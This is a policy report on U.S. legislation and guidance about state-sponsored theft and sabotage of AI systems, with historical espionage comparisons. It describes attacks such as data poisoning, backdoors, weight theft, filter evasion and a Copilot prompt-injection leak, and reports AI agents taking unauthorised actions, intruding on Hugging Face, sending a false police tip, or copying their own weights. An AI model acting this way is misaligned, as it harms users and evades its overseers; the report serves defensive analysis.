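# Cyber threats that speed up a rival state's AI and cyber threats that compromise AI systems

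## Where the distinction comes from and the terms it uses

A state that breaks into another country's artificial intelligence (AI) companies can gain from it in two ways. It can learn things that speed up its own AI work, or it can get into a position to expose, corrupt or shut down AI systems that other people depend on. Both possibilities entered American law on 18 December 2025 with U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), one section of the yearly act that authorises defence spending. In it Congress told the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also defends the government's most sensitive networks, to write guidance on protecting AI from hostile states. The director has to identify the parts of AI's supply chain and development that, if a hostile state got access to them, would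 contribute to that state's progress on advanced AI "or would provide opportunities" to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI systems or their supply chains. (The last three nouns are standard terms in computer security. Roughly, they mean that a system keeps its secrets, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it works when someone needs it.)

This report uses two labels for the two sides of that "or". An acceleration threat is an intrusion, or other extraction, that lets a rival state reach an AI capability sooner than it otherwise would. A compromise threat is an intrusion that breaches the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or its supply chain. Congress used neither label, and its members did not start with two alternatives.

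### How Congress arrived at the wording

The first version covered only theft. On 11 June 2025, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House of Representatives introduced H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), to have the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook". The playbook would identify components or information that would "meaningfully contribute to progress" by a thief who obtained them, such as AI models, their key components, and the "core insights" behind training, running and engineering advanced systems. The bill defined theft to include hacking, insiders, side-channel attacks (which work out secrets from physical traces such as a chip's timing or power use) and the "exploitation of public interfaces", a phrase broad enough to cover a company that copies a model's abilities by asking it many questions. But the bill covered only AI so capable that, in the NSA director's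 judgement, its theft would pose a grave threat to national security.

Senator Todd Young added the second half of the distinction five months later, on 19 November, in S. 3202, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), which covered sabotage as well as theft. The bill would have the NSA look for elements of the supply chain that would "meaningfully contribute to the actor's ability" either to develop such AI or to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI systems. "Meaningfully" most naturally applies to both alternatives. When the House intelligence committee reported its own bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), on 28 November, the section on AI security still dealt only with theft, so the second alternative seems to have come from the Senate.

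The text that became law less than three weeks later follows neither bill closely and drops the word "meaningfully". Read literally, it covers any contribution to a rival's progress and any opportunity to compromise an AI system. Even a developer's staff directory gives an intruder an opportunity, since it shows whom to deceive, though it is clearly less important than the developer's best model. Congress has in effect left it to the NSA's director to rank such items by importance.

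Section 6601 also omits the bills' deadlines for reports to Congress, which were 90 and 270 days in H.R. 3919 and 180 and 365 days in S. 3202. It doesn't define theft or the AI supply chain, and it covers only nation-states, while both bills had included "other highly resourced actors". It also leaves out an analysis the House members had wanted of how the government might build advanced AI in its own highly secure facility. It is hard to tell whether Congress dropped "meaningfully" on purpose. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* sets out a commentary on this part of the act, negotiated by the two chambers' intelligence committees. It discusses Section 6602, on the intelligence agencies' own use of AI, in some detail but doesn't discuss Section 6601.

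### What the enacted text covers

The final wording is best read as covering both theft and sabotage, although the clause stating the guidance's purpose says only that the NSA is to "defend artificial intelligence technologies from technology theft". Sabotage appears later, in the list of what the director must do when developing the guidance. The items on that list are compulsory, and corrupting a model or knocking it offline is not ordinarily theft, so a reading limited to theft would leave the reference to sabotage with little content. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, also takes the section to cover both, and treats it separately from Section 1513 of the same act, which concerns security standards for the AI that the Defense Department adopts.

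A bigger difficulty in classifying attacks is that Section 6601 requires the NSA to list things an adversary might reach, not kinds of attack. The list helps defenders decide what to protect, but it doesn't show what kind of harm an intrusion has done. If one intruder copies a finished model and another overwrites part of it, both have reached the same element, but only the first has gained a model. Other attacks need no inside access, such as a flood of junk traffic that takes an AI service offline. A classification of intrusions therefore has to be derived from the two effects that Congress named in the statute, by asking which of them each intrusion has or could have.

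### The state of the guidance

The work falls to an NSA office that recently changed its name. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's outgoing director, announced it as the AI Security Center in September 2023, according to Associated Press' *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023), and Congress wrote it into law in the previous defence act. The agency now presents it on a page headed *Super Intelligence Security Center*, after President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* explains that the new term covers the same technologies, so the new name alone does not imply a change of subject.

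As of early December 2026, searches of the NSA's website and the press found no document that the agency identifies as the Section 6601 guidance. The guidance may exist anyway. Congress set no date for it and allowed the director to publish it at classified levels.

Two public documents come close to drawing parts of this distinction. In March 2026 the NSA issued guidance on the AI supply chain, which mostly covers the compromise side. *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, a summary by the digital-policy project CADE, describes a chain of training data, models, software, hardware, infrastructure and outside services, with risks that include data tampering and extraction. On the acceleration side, the NSA and two other agencies warned in September that Chinese companies were copying American models by querying them on an industrial scale, as ExecutiveGov's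 *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reported.

The agency's other AI publications since the law was enacted are less relevant. In April, NSA (2026) joined Australian and other partners in publishing advice on adopting AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence. *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments* (Jamison, 2026) describes a May information sheet on a protocol that connects models to other software. The voluntary practices that ExecutiveGov covered in October concern agents that break their operators' rules without being told to, with no foreign state involved. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* covers an early December advisory on encryption.

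A White House memorandum of June 2026 also addresses both acceleration and compromise. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), President Trump directed the defence secretary, the NSA's director and other officials to work with companies on security protocols, so that adversaries cannot steal, copy or compromise advanced models. Theft and copying count as acceleration because they could speed up a rival's AI development.

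### How a model is made and run

What an intruder can gain or damage depends on how developers build AI systems. The definition of the AI supply chain in Senator Young's bill, S. 3202, is a fair list of the parts involved: models, the computing environments for training and running them, training and test data, software frameworks, and other necessary components.

A developer starts with data. For a language model, the developer gathers, cleans and filters a vast amount of text and computer code, and adds smaller sets of examples that people or other models have written to show what a good answer looks like. HSToday's *NSA's AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices* reported that the NSA, in its May 2025 guidance, counts the data used to develop, test and operate an AI system as a vital part of the supply chain.

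The developer also needs algorithms, meaning a design for the model, a method for training it, and the code that carries out both. Much of their value lies in algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI better or cheaper to build. These insights are harder to guard than a finished model, which a developer can keep on a few secured servers. The research organisation RAND points out that insights are spread over code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen.

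Then comes computing power, which for the largest models means many thousands of specialised chips in data centres, running for weeks or months. The chips do the training. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A language model begins with weights that are close to random. The training software feeds it a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or fragment of a word, and measures how wrong the prediction was. For every weight it then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction:

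new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope of the error)

If a weight is 0.50, the slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The software repeatedly adjusts billions of weights this way as it works through the data. No engineer picks the final values, and a person who looks at them learns very little about how the model will behave. An attacker who slipped bad examples into the data may therefore leave nothing in the weights that an inspector would notice.

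Chips fail and long training runs crash, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current weights. A late checkpoint is a usable model, though less well trained than the final one, so the developer has to guard it too. After the main run, the developer usually trains the model further on examples of good answers and on scores for the model's own answers, to turn a text predictor into a useful assistant.

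Training produces a set of files that hold the model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Anyone with those files, suitable code and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it.

Deployment means loading the weights onto servers and letting people use them, through a website or through an interface that other programs can call. The model now does the same kind of calculation as in training but no longer changes its weights. Around it the developer puts standing instructions, filters that block harmful requests, and logs of what users ask. At each of these points an intruder could read something, alter something or stop something:

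| Part | Read | Alter | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Copy a costly or private collection | Plant examples that make the model misbehave (poisoning) | Delete the collection or lock its owner out |
| Algorithms and code | Learn techniques that improve a rival's models | Slip faults into the training software | Wipe the code or block access to it |
| Computing power | Observe what the chips are processing | Make the machines miscalculate | Cut off electricity, cooling or the network |
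| Training run and checkpoints | Copy a part-trained model | Change the settings or the saved weights | Crash the run and destroy the saved copies |
| Finished weights | Copy the model outright | Insert a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off (a backdoor) | Erase or encrypt the files |
| Deployed service | Read users' conversations, or train another model on the answers (distillation) | Change the instructions or filters around the model | Overload the service |

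### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The three columns correspond to the three terms in the statute. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and systems can read the information. A medical record, for example, is confidential if only the patient and her doctors can open it. Integrity means that nobody has altered the information without authorisation, which for AI covers the data, code, weights and outputs. A bank balance, for example, should change only when someone authorised to do so moves money. Availability means that the system works when its authorised users need it, as an emergency telephone line must at any hour.

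The NSA applied these terms to AI before Congress did. Mitchell (2024) reported in *National Security Agency issues guidance on safe deployment of artificial intelligence* that the agency's April 2024 guide to deploying AI systems aimed to improve their confidentiality, integrity and availability. On its current page, the NSA also defines security more loosely, as keeping AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Revealing concerns confidentiality, while learning and doing mostly concern integrity. No verb in the phrase is specific to availability, though the agency names it two sentences later.

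A system can lose one of the three and keep the others. An intruder who copies a model's weights breaches only confidentiality. The developer still has its model, unaltered and running, and may not discover the theft for months, whereas a service shutdown is usually obvious within minutes. If a rival state obtains the weights, the theft may also advance that state's own AI, and so fall under both of the alternatives that Congress joined with "or".

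## Two tests that overlap: the effect on the rival and the effect on the system

The theft of weights can fall under both alternatives in Section 6601, because one concerns the thief's own AI programme and the other concerns the victim's system. Classifying an event therefore requires testing it against each alternative separately.

The acceleration test asks whether an event lets a rival state reach an AI capability sooner than it otherwise would. "Otherwise" here means through its own work, together with whatever other people openly offer it. Suppose a state's laboratories were on course to build a model that finds software flaws unaided by June 2028, and a stolen training method lets them do it by March. The theft has gained them three months:

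time gained = date without the event − date with the event

If the rival's laboratories already knew the method or cannot use it, the theft saves them no time and so fails the test, even if it embarrasses the victim.

An event meets the compromise test if it breaches the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or its supply chain, regardless of who caused it or what they did next. For example, a teenager who reads a developer's private files breaches confidentiality, just as a foreign intelligence service would.

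An event can meet both tests, one of them, or neither:

| | Breaches the victim's system | Leaves the victim's system intact |
|---|---|---|
| Rival gains time | A rival state copies a model's weights and puts them to use | A rival trains its own model on answers it got through purchased accounts (distillation), or a researcher talks indiscreetly about an unpublished technique |
| Rival gains no time | An intruder poisons a developer's training data | A rival's engineers read published papers |

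Some of these placements are open to dispute. Published papers help rivals, sometimes enormously. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, came from a paper that Google researchers published in 2017. But researchers chose to make these papers available to everyone, so the test counts them as something a state could have used anyway. Otherwise, it would treat the whole open scientific literature as a threat. A government worried about open publication can ask researchers to publish less, but that is a matter of publication policy, which better security won't address.

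Distillation through purchased accounts is harder to classify. On the usual reading, the buyer has broken a contract but the seller's system has kept its security properties, because it gave a paying customer the same answers it would have given any other. But many AI companies refuse customers from certain countries. If the buyer used a false name to evade such a ban, one could argue that an unauthorised person was reading the answers, which is a breach of confidentiality. H.R. 3919 is closer to this second reading, since it counts the exploitation of public interfaces as theft. The two readings differ on whether "authorised" describes the account or the person using it. The usual reading seems more useful, because an engineer looking for a fault in the system would find it working as designed.

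The indiscreet researcher is a similar case. The researcher revealed a secret to someone who had no right to it, but nobody entered, altered or stopped an AI system.

### Confidentiality breaches that don't help a rival build AI

The two tests can overlap only when an attack breaches confidentiality. An intruder who only corrupts a model or knocks it offline gives the rival's engineers no new information. Such sabotage can still narrow the gap between two states by slowing the leader, but the acceleration test measures the rival's own progress, not the gap. An intruder who reads information may find something useful for building AI, but often does not.

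An intelligence service might use a language model to summarise reports and draft assessments. An intruder who can see the analysts' prompts learns what they are curious about, and so what they don't yet know. The documents the analysts attach may identify sources or describe equipment, and the model's answers show which conclusions the service is moving towards. This could be disastrous for the service, but it would tell the intruder's AI engineers almost nothing about how to train a better model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists several of this sort, including leaking information from user interactions, extracting prompts, and compromising other resources connected to the model.

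The amount of data matters too, because a rival who collected millions of good answers could train a model on them, and the espionage would then also be distillation. A few thousand prompts about troop movements are unlikely to be much use for training a model.

An intruder may also copy a model to learn how to evade it. A detection model, such as a spam filter or a program that looks for military vehicles in satellite images, sorts inputs into harmless and suspicious. Someone with a private copy can try different disguises until the model classifies one as harmless, without the owner seeing the failed attempts. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack made with full knowledge of a system a white-box attack, and use it to represent the worst case a defender might face. Researchers have evaded detectors of malicious software, infected documents and network intrusions, among others.

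The security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers showed in 2019 that an attacker may not need the original model. An email filter from the company Proofpoint left its scores visible in message headers. Pearce and Landers collected the scores, trained a copy of the filter on them, and used the copy to learn what sort of message the real filter would rate well. A copied spam filter wouldn't bring any state closer to advanced AI, but it would help an attacker get a malicious email delivered. A loss of confidentiality can thus lead to a loss of integrity, because the attacker can get the filter to give the answers they want.

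The same theft would pass the acceleration test if the detector were better than anything the rival already had. A navy that copied a superior system for finding submarines could use it to hunt other navies' submarines as well as to hide its own, and it would have gained the ability to hunt them that well earlier than it otherwise would.

In January 2025 the security company Wiz reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' conversations in plain text, secret keys and details of the company's internal systems. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz alerted the company. It isn't publicly known whether anyone else had found it first. The conversations alone would have given a rival developer little, but the keys might have led to something more valuable. Wiz also said that a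 visitor could have taken control of the database, which would have put its integrity at risk as well.

### How a defender notices that someone is reading

The owner of a system has to look for traces to catch someone who only reads data. The most basic traces are access logs, which record which account opened what, when, and from where. A reviewer, or more often a program, compares the logs with normal behaviour and picks out anomalies, such as an account that suddenly opens ten times as many files as usual at four in the morning. This works only if the intruder can't edit the logs. The NSA and two other agencies recommend tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs in their October 2026 practices on AI incidents, according to the National Law Review.

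Defenders also plant decoys, such as a fake document or a login that no employee has any reason to use. Anyone who touches one has either made a mistake or means harm, so decoys produce few false alarms. The October practices recommend these "canaries" to catch AI agents that have strayed outside their limits, and decoys also work on human intruders. But an intruder who knows exactly which file to take may never touch one.

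The queries sent to an AI system can reveal an intruder. A payroll account that is suddenly used to ask an assistant about weapons procurement is worth investigating. So is an account used to send a detector thousands of nearly identical inputs, because an intruder might do this to map the boundary between what the detector classifies as harmless and as suspicious. But if the intruder has already copied the detector to their own machine, the owner can't see any further queries, and the last good chance to detect the intruder was during the copying.

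Some leaks leave misleading records. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something related, the assistant could follow the instructions and send internal information out of the company, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. If someone had used the flaw, the access log might have shown only an authorised assistant fetching files for an authorised employee.

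More than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed this sort of problem at a NIST workshop in May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reported the workshop's finding that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss such hidden instructions (known as prompt injection), as well as changes in a model's behaviour. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce what happened, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. One proposal was to record the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its network traffic. That would help with a case like Copilot's, but the records would contain secrets and would need guarding too.

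### NIST's classification by the attacker's objective

Government bodies have drawn up other classifications of AI incidents for their own purposes. The most detailed is the NIST catalogue, in which Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks mainly by which property of a system the attacker wants to violate. For predictive AI, which classifies things or makes forecasts, the categories are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. These correspond to the standard security properties of availability, integrity and confidentiality. Researchers in this field tend to write "privacy" instead of "confidentiality", and they use it for a model's weights and design as well as for personal data. For generative AI, which produces text, images or code, the catalogue adds misuse, which covers attacks that get round a model's safeguards so that it will help with something harmful.

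One technique can appear under several headings. Prompt injection is listed under all four, because an attacker could use it to stall a model, distort its answers, extract secrets or unlock forbidden help. Vassilev and colleagues also record when in a model's life an attack takes place, what the attacker must control, and how much the attacker must know. Engineers need these details, and neither of the two tests supplies them. An engineer who knows that a certain kind of backdoor requires control over both the training data and the later inputs, for instance, knows what to guard.

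Misuse is a gap in the two tests. If a criminal uses prompts to get past a model's safeguards and get help with a fraud, no rival state comes closer to advanced AI. It is arguable whether the model's integrity has suffered, because nobody has altered the model, but it is doing what its developer tried to prevent.

The NIST catalogue has the opposite gap, because it has no category for what the attacker gains. Someone who extracts a shop's sales-forecasting model and a state that extracts the world's most advanced model would both come under "model extraction". Vassilev and colleagues also leave conventional break-ins to older classifications. Their scope therefore excludes an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and copies a model's weights, which is perhaps the clearest case of an event that meets both tests. As for distillation, their index lists model extraction under predictive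 AI but not under generative AI. That omission may mean little, because NIST has posted a notice of an error on the page where the index begins.

Another difference is that NIST's headings describe attackers' goals, while the two tests concern the effects of attacks. An attacker trying to steal a model may crash it by accident, and investigators can usually confirm the crash long before they can establish the attacker's aim.

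### The incident list in S. 4656

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand took a more practical approach in S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which she introduced in June. The bill would oblige companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to the Defense Department to report "covered incidents". Six categories come with a deadline for the first report, and they compare with the two tests as follows:

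| Covered incident | Does the rival gain time? | Is there a breach? | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights or unauthorised access to them, including attempts | Yes, if a rival can use them | Yes, if the attempt succeeds | 72 hours |
| A foreign adversary's attempts to reach sensitive information, systems or intellectual property | Possibly | Possibly | 72 hours |
| Compromise of the supply chain | Possibly | Usually | 72 hours |
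| Poisoning or unauthorised alteration of data, checkpoints, instructions, filters or monitoring | No | Yes | 72 hours |
| Discovery of a serious weakness or backdoor | Not yet | Not necessarily | 7 days |
| Worrying model behaviour that the Department had not heard about | No | Not necessarily | 7 days |

A seventh category takes in anything else that the defence secretary decides is urgent.

The list's advantage over the two tests is that it includes warnings. A government would want to hear the same week about a failed attempt to steal a company's model weights, even though the attempt gave the rival nothing and may not have breached any system. It would also want to hear that quickly about a weakness that nobody has yet exploited. The bill also covers behaviour that need not involve an outsider, such as a model deceiving its users, trying to copy its own weights elsewhere, or proving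 able to automate research towards more powerful AI.

The category on foreign adversaries covers some cases that the compromise test leaves out. It lists insiders, covert affiliations and "other deceptive means", and it applies to intellectual property as well as systems. A foreign agent who befriends a researcher to learn a training technique would fit, and a state that uses front companies to buy accounts for distillation probably would too.

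The bill is weaker on consequences because it would not require contractors to estimate how much a rival has gained, although the secretary could add that requirement. A contractor's report would have to state whether anyone had accessed, altered, degraded, poisoned or removed weights, data, source code and other listed items, and assess the effect on the Department's missions and users. Contractors would seldom be able to estimate a rival's gain. The NSA's AI Security Center, which would receive a copy of each report, is better placed to try because it can draw on foreign intelligence.

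### When the AI system is the source

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, deals with a different kind of event, the control incident. It sets out ten voluntary measures for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. (CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps protect civilian networks.) The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The National Law Review explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a system is the target.

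The agencies' definition of an incident includes harms that meet neither test. An agent might make an unauthorised payment, contact a stranger, or move machinery when it shouldn't. These actions may not benefit a rival, expose confidential data, or stop any computer from running. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that fell short of an incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

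The categories overlap when an agent attacks somebody else's system. In the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security vendor Mitiga counted roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions, all disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026. About half the incidents reached an outside party, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The intrusion there meets the compromise test because Hugging Face is part of many companies' AI supply chain, but no state was behind it and none is known to have gained time from it.

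The agencies exclude actions that an adversary caused. If an agent leaks documents because it read a web page with hidden instructions, or because someone had planted a backdoor in the model, they treat the agent as instructed, and the event belongs with ordinary cyberattacks, where the compromise test covers it. This distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply in the first hours, when an operator may see only that an agent is sending files somewhere it shouldn't. To find out whether anyone instructed the agent, the operator needs records that neither the agent nor an intruder could have changed. The Mitiga executive, whose company has a commercial interest here, recommends relying on the logs of the system that the agent acted on and treating the agent's own account as a claim to be checked. He notes that a false tip sent to the Philadelphia police by one of Anthropic's models went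 undetected for 72 days.

NIST may include the same division in its general guidance on handling incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a possible Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The two tests fall almost entirely under Part A. They also don't cover the use of AI as a tool against other targets, which Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, illustrates with AI that writes more convincing deceptive emails. Such an email might give an intruder access to an AI company's servers, but the tests would apply to what the intruder did once inside.

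### Whether theft is just another confidentiality breach

A critic could object that the acceleration test is redundant, because stealing information means reading it without authorisation, which is already a breach of confidentiality. On this view, the U.S. Congress could have left out the words about a rival's progress without losing anything.

Distillation and the indiscreet researcher are problems for the critic because both save a rival time without breaching any system, on the usual reading. The critic can consistently widen the meaning of confidentiality to include both, which would make every acceleration threat a confidentiality breach. But some confidentiality breaches would still not be acceleration threats, as in the examples of the intelligence service's prompts and the spam filter. A defender has to distinguish these from acceleration threats because the two call for different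 measures.

After someone has read an intelligence service's prompts, the service can replace the stolen logins, warn the people whose names appeared, and change the plans that the prompts revealed. Many of the secrets will be out of date within a year. The owner of a copied detector can retrain or replace it, so that the intruder's copy becomes a poor guide to the real one. Neither remedy does much about stolen weights, because the copy will run just as well whatever the owner does to the passwords or the original. The remaining options are to make the copy harder to use, for instance by restricting the rival's supply of chips, and to revise any policy that assumed a longer lead. A developer whose data was poisoned can go back to a clean checkpoint and train from there.

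The critic is more convincing about prevention. Strong logins, prompt software updates and careful vetting of staff keep out intruders whatever their aim, and a small developer with little money would probably start with the same few measures under either test. The distinction matters more when a defender has to choose what to protect best or how to respond to an intrusion.

A more serious objection is that nobody can run the acceleration test when it is most needed. Within the 72 hours that S. 4656 allows, a company with good logs can often tell whether someone copied its files, but not when a foreign laboratory would have reached the same capability unaided. The laboratory itself may not know. The compromise test should therefore come first. For some time afterwards, the acceleration test will yield only a forecast, based on what the intruder took, what the rival already knew, and whether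 the rival has the chips and people to use what was taken.

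## When stolen information speeds up a rival

Stealing valuable information speeds up a rival's AI only if four conditions hold. The information must be new to the rival. The rival must have the computing power, people and surrounding know-how to apply it. The information must still be worth applying by the time the rival uses it. And the rival must not have been about to discover, buy or read the same thing anyway.

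### Thefts that gained little

David Greenglass, a machinist at the American atomic laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence rough sketches of bomb parts in 1945. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the same laboratory, gave it a far fuller description that year, so the sketches contained little that was new to Moscow. They may have helped Moscow check what Fuchs had said, which was useful to a government as suspicious as Stalin's, but stolen information helps a rival much less when the rival already has it from another source.

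East Germany's spies worked hard to get Western chip technology, but the country couldn't fully use what they obtained. In 1988 its engineers presented a one-megabit memory chip to its leader, Erich Honecker. Its factories never managed to make the chip in large numbers, while Japanese companies were already selling theirs around the world. The Soviet Union had similar trouble. According to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017), its stolen technology often led to technical dead ends, and backward economies in general struggle to fit such technology into their industries.

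Stolen information can also become outdated after a rival receives it. Fuchs passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb. In 1950 American physicists calculated that the design was unlikely to work, and the next year they found a different one. British police had arrested Fuchs in February 1950, so he couldn't send the correction, and one group of Soviet physicists went on studying a version of the abandoned design until 1954. An AI laboratory that stole a promising training method could similarly waste months on it if the inventors later dropped it.

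Some thefts save the thief money more than time. In 2011 the Chinese wind-turbine maker Sinovel stole control software from American Superconductor, though it was the company's largest customer and could have kept buying from it. *America's Endangered AI* (Heiding and Inglis, Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that the theft cost American Superconductor hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and stock value.

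Publication can also make stolen information less valuable. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and kept the training method secret. In January 2025 China's DeepSeek published a paper on how it had trained a comparable model. A third country whose spies had stolen OpenAI's method that autumn would have had about four months to use it before DeepSeek published a workable alternative.

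### How much time the Soviet bomb project saved

The best-known estimates of time gained from stolen information concern the first Soviet atomic bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet scientists tested their bomb in August 1949. The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which implies that the intelligence saved very roughly two years. In 1951, a committee of the U.S. Congress had estimated that it saved eighteen months or more.

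One reason to think the saving was so modest is that Soviet physicists also had their own design, which they tested in September 1951. It was lighter and considerably more powerful than the copy. The comparison isn't clean, because they had learned a lot from building the copy by then. Still, it's hard to believe that physicists capable of this would have needed many more years without Fuchs.

The other reason is that the Soviet Union had very little uranium in 1945, and stolen documents could not supply it. The country had to find and mine the ore, build a reactor, and run it long enough to make plutonium. If the physicists had a good drawing of the bomb a year before the plutonium was ready, a better drawing would not have saved any time, whereas a tip about a quicker way to make plutonium might have brought the test forward. The time a theft saves therefore depends on whether it helps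 with whatever is holding the project up.

The Soviet leadership also saved less work than it could have. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret-police chief who ran the project, feared that the intelligence might be disinformation. Only a few scientists could see it, and others had to repeat calculations that the Americans had already done. A government that stole an AI training method would similarly have to choose between trusting it and paying for experiments to check it.

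### What a thief can absorb

The bomb was a single project, and historians can only judge how it would have gone without the stolen information. For East Germany, researchers can test the effect of spying statistically, because a database from its foreign intelligence service survived the collapse of the regime. The database lists 189,725 pieces of information that informants supplied between 1970 and 1989, each with a date, a source and keywords. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses these records to estimate the effect of the spying on East German industry.

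The two economists used the keywords to match each item to the industries it concerned. They then asked whether industries that received more stolen information later narrowed the gap with their West German counterparts. They measured the gap in total factor productivity, roughly the output that an industry's quantities of labour and equipment don't explain. They accounted for each country's own research and for how far behind each East German industry had started.

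One worry is that the Stasi, the East German security ministry, may have targeted industries that the government was determined to improve anyway. In their working paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) therefore repeated the analysis using only informants who were already active at the start of the period, and then using the sudden loss of certain informants. Both versions gave somewhat larger effects than the original. The economists also found no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed economies, where there should have been none.

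The working paper's main estimate was that a one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of stolen information narrowed the productivity gap by 6.9 percentage points. BSE's *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary of the research, puts that increase at 1.4 items per million euros of output. In the published article, Glitz and Meyersson estimated that the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. If East Germany had been 40 per cent as productive as the West, for example, it would have been about 35 per cent as productive without its spies.

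The spying helped, but East Germany remained far behind. According to the working paper, the gap in electronics was 416 per cent in 1989 and would have been an estimated 562 per cent without espionage. A relatively small number of high-quality items accounted for most of the benefit, so the volume of stolen files is a poor guide to what a thief has gained. The effect was larger in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German frontier, presumably because engineers there could make better use of what they received.

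Espionage also tended to crowd out East Germany's own research. That makes the gain from theft harder to estimate, because without spies the country might have spent more on its laboratories. Any calculation that removes the stolen information and holds everything else constant will overstate the gain.

Historians have been less impressed by East Germany's technology spying than the economists have been. Zatlin, in *Out of Sight*, studied the career of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of the country's most capable spies, and argued that the Stasi was better at observing things than at working out what they meant. Kristie Macrakis, who worked from the Stasi's files, concluded that its technology spying ultimately failed because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs. These accounts are broadly consistent with the statistics, because a programme can waste most of its effort and still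 gain overall if a few of its thefts are valuable enough.

Complex weapons seem especially hard to copy. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli compared two attempts. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to build battleships to match Britain's new *Dreadnought*, because its shipyards and steelmakers already had most of the necessary skills. China has found it much harder to match the American F-22 fighter, even though Chinese hackers stole data on American military aircraft. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the F-22, and at first flew with Russian engines. Gilli and Gilli argue that China has struggled because modern weapons depend on know-how that engineers build up over years of trial and error, which stolen files don't contain.

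Gilli and Gilli asked whether a thief can catch up, but a state can gain years from a theft without catching up. China might have had to wait much longer for the J-20 without the stolen data. It is also unclear how far their argument applies to technology that civilian companies develop. Michael Horowitz, who replied to them in the journal, had argued in 2018 that AI could spread between militaries quite quickly if commercial companies drove its development and the military versions resembled the civilian ones.

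### The record of thefts from American companies

Heiding and Inglis make a much stronger claim about theft. They write that researchers at Harvard and Berkeley have catalogued more than 300 severe incidents of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual-property theft between 1995 and 2024, and that foreign adversaries used these incidents to speed up their own development. The catalogue is probably the one in Kao and Tadepalli's *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (2026), which covers the same years. Kao and Tadepalli are economists at those two universities, and they thank Heiding in the paper.

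But the numbers don't match those of Kao and Tadepalli, who count 164 attempted thefts and attribute 129 of them to China. In 38 of the 164, the thieves failed to deliver anything. Kao and Tadepalli's December 2025 draft, written before the article came out, also has 164. Heiding and Inglis may have used a larger, unpublished version, but 164 is the figure that others can check. Counts like these also depend on what the compiler includes. The think tank CSIS separately lists 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage since 2000.

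Some cases in the catalogue could hardly have advanced anyone's technology. A manager at a Chinese plant of Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler company, gave a local competitor Orbit's pricing information. A technical director at the paint company Valspar downloaded its trade secrets to take to a new job in Shanghai, but the authorities arrested him before he could deliver them.

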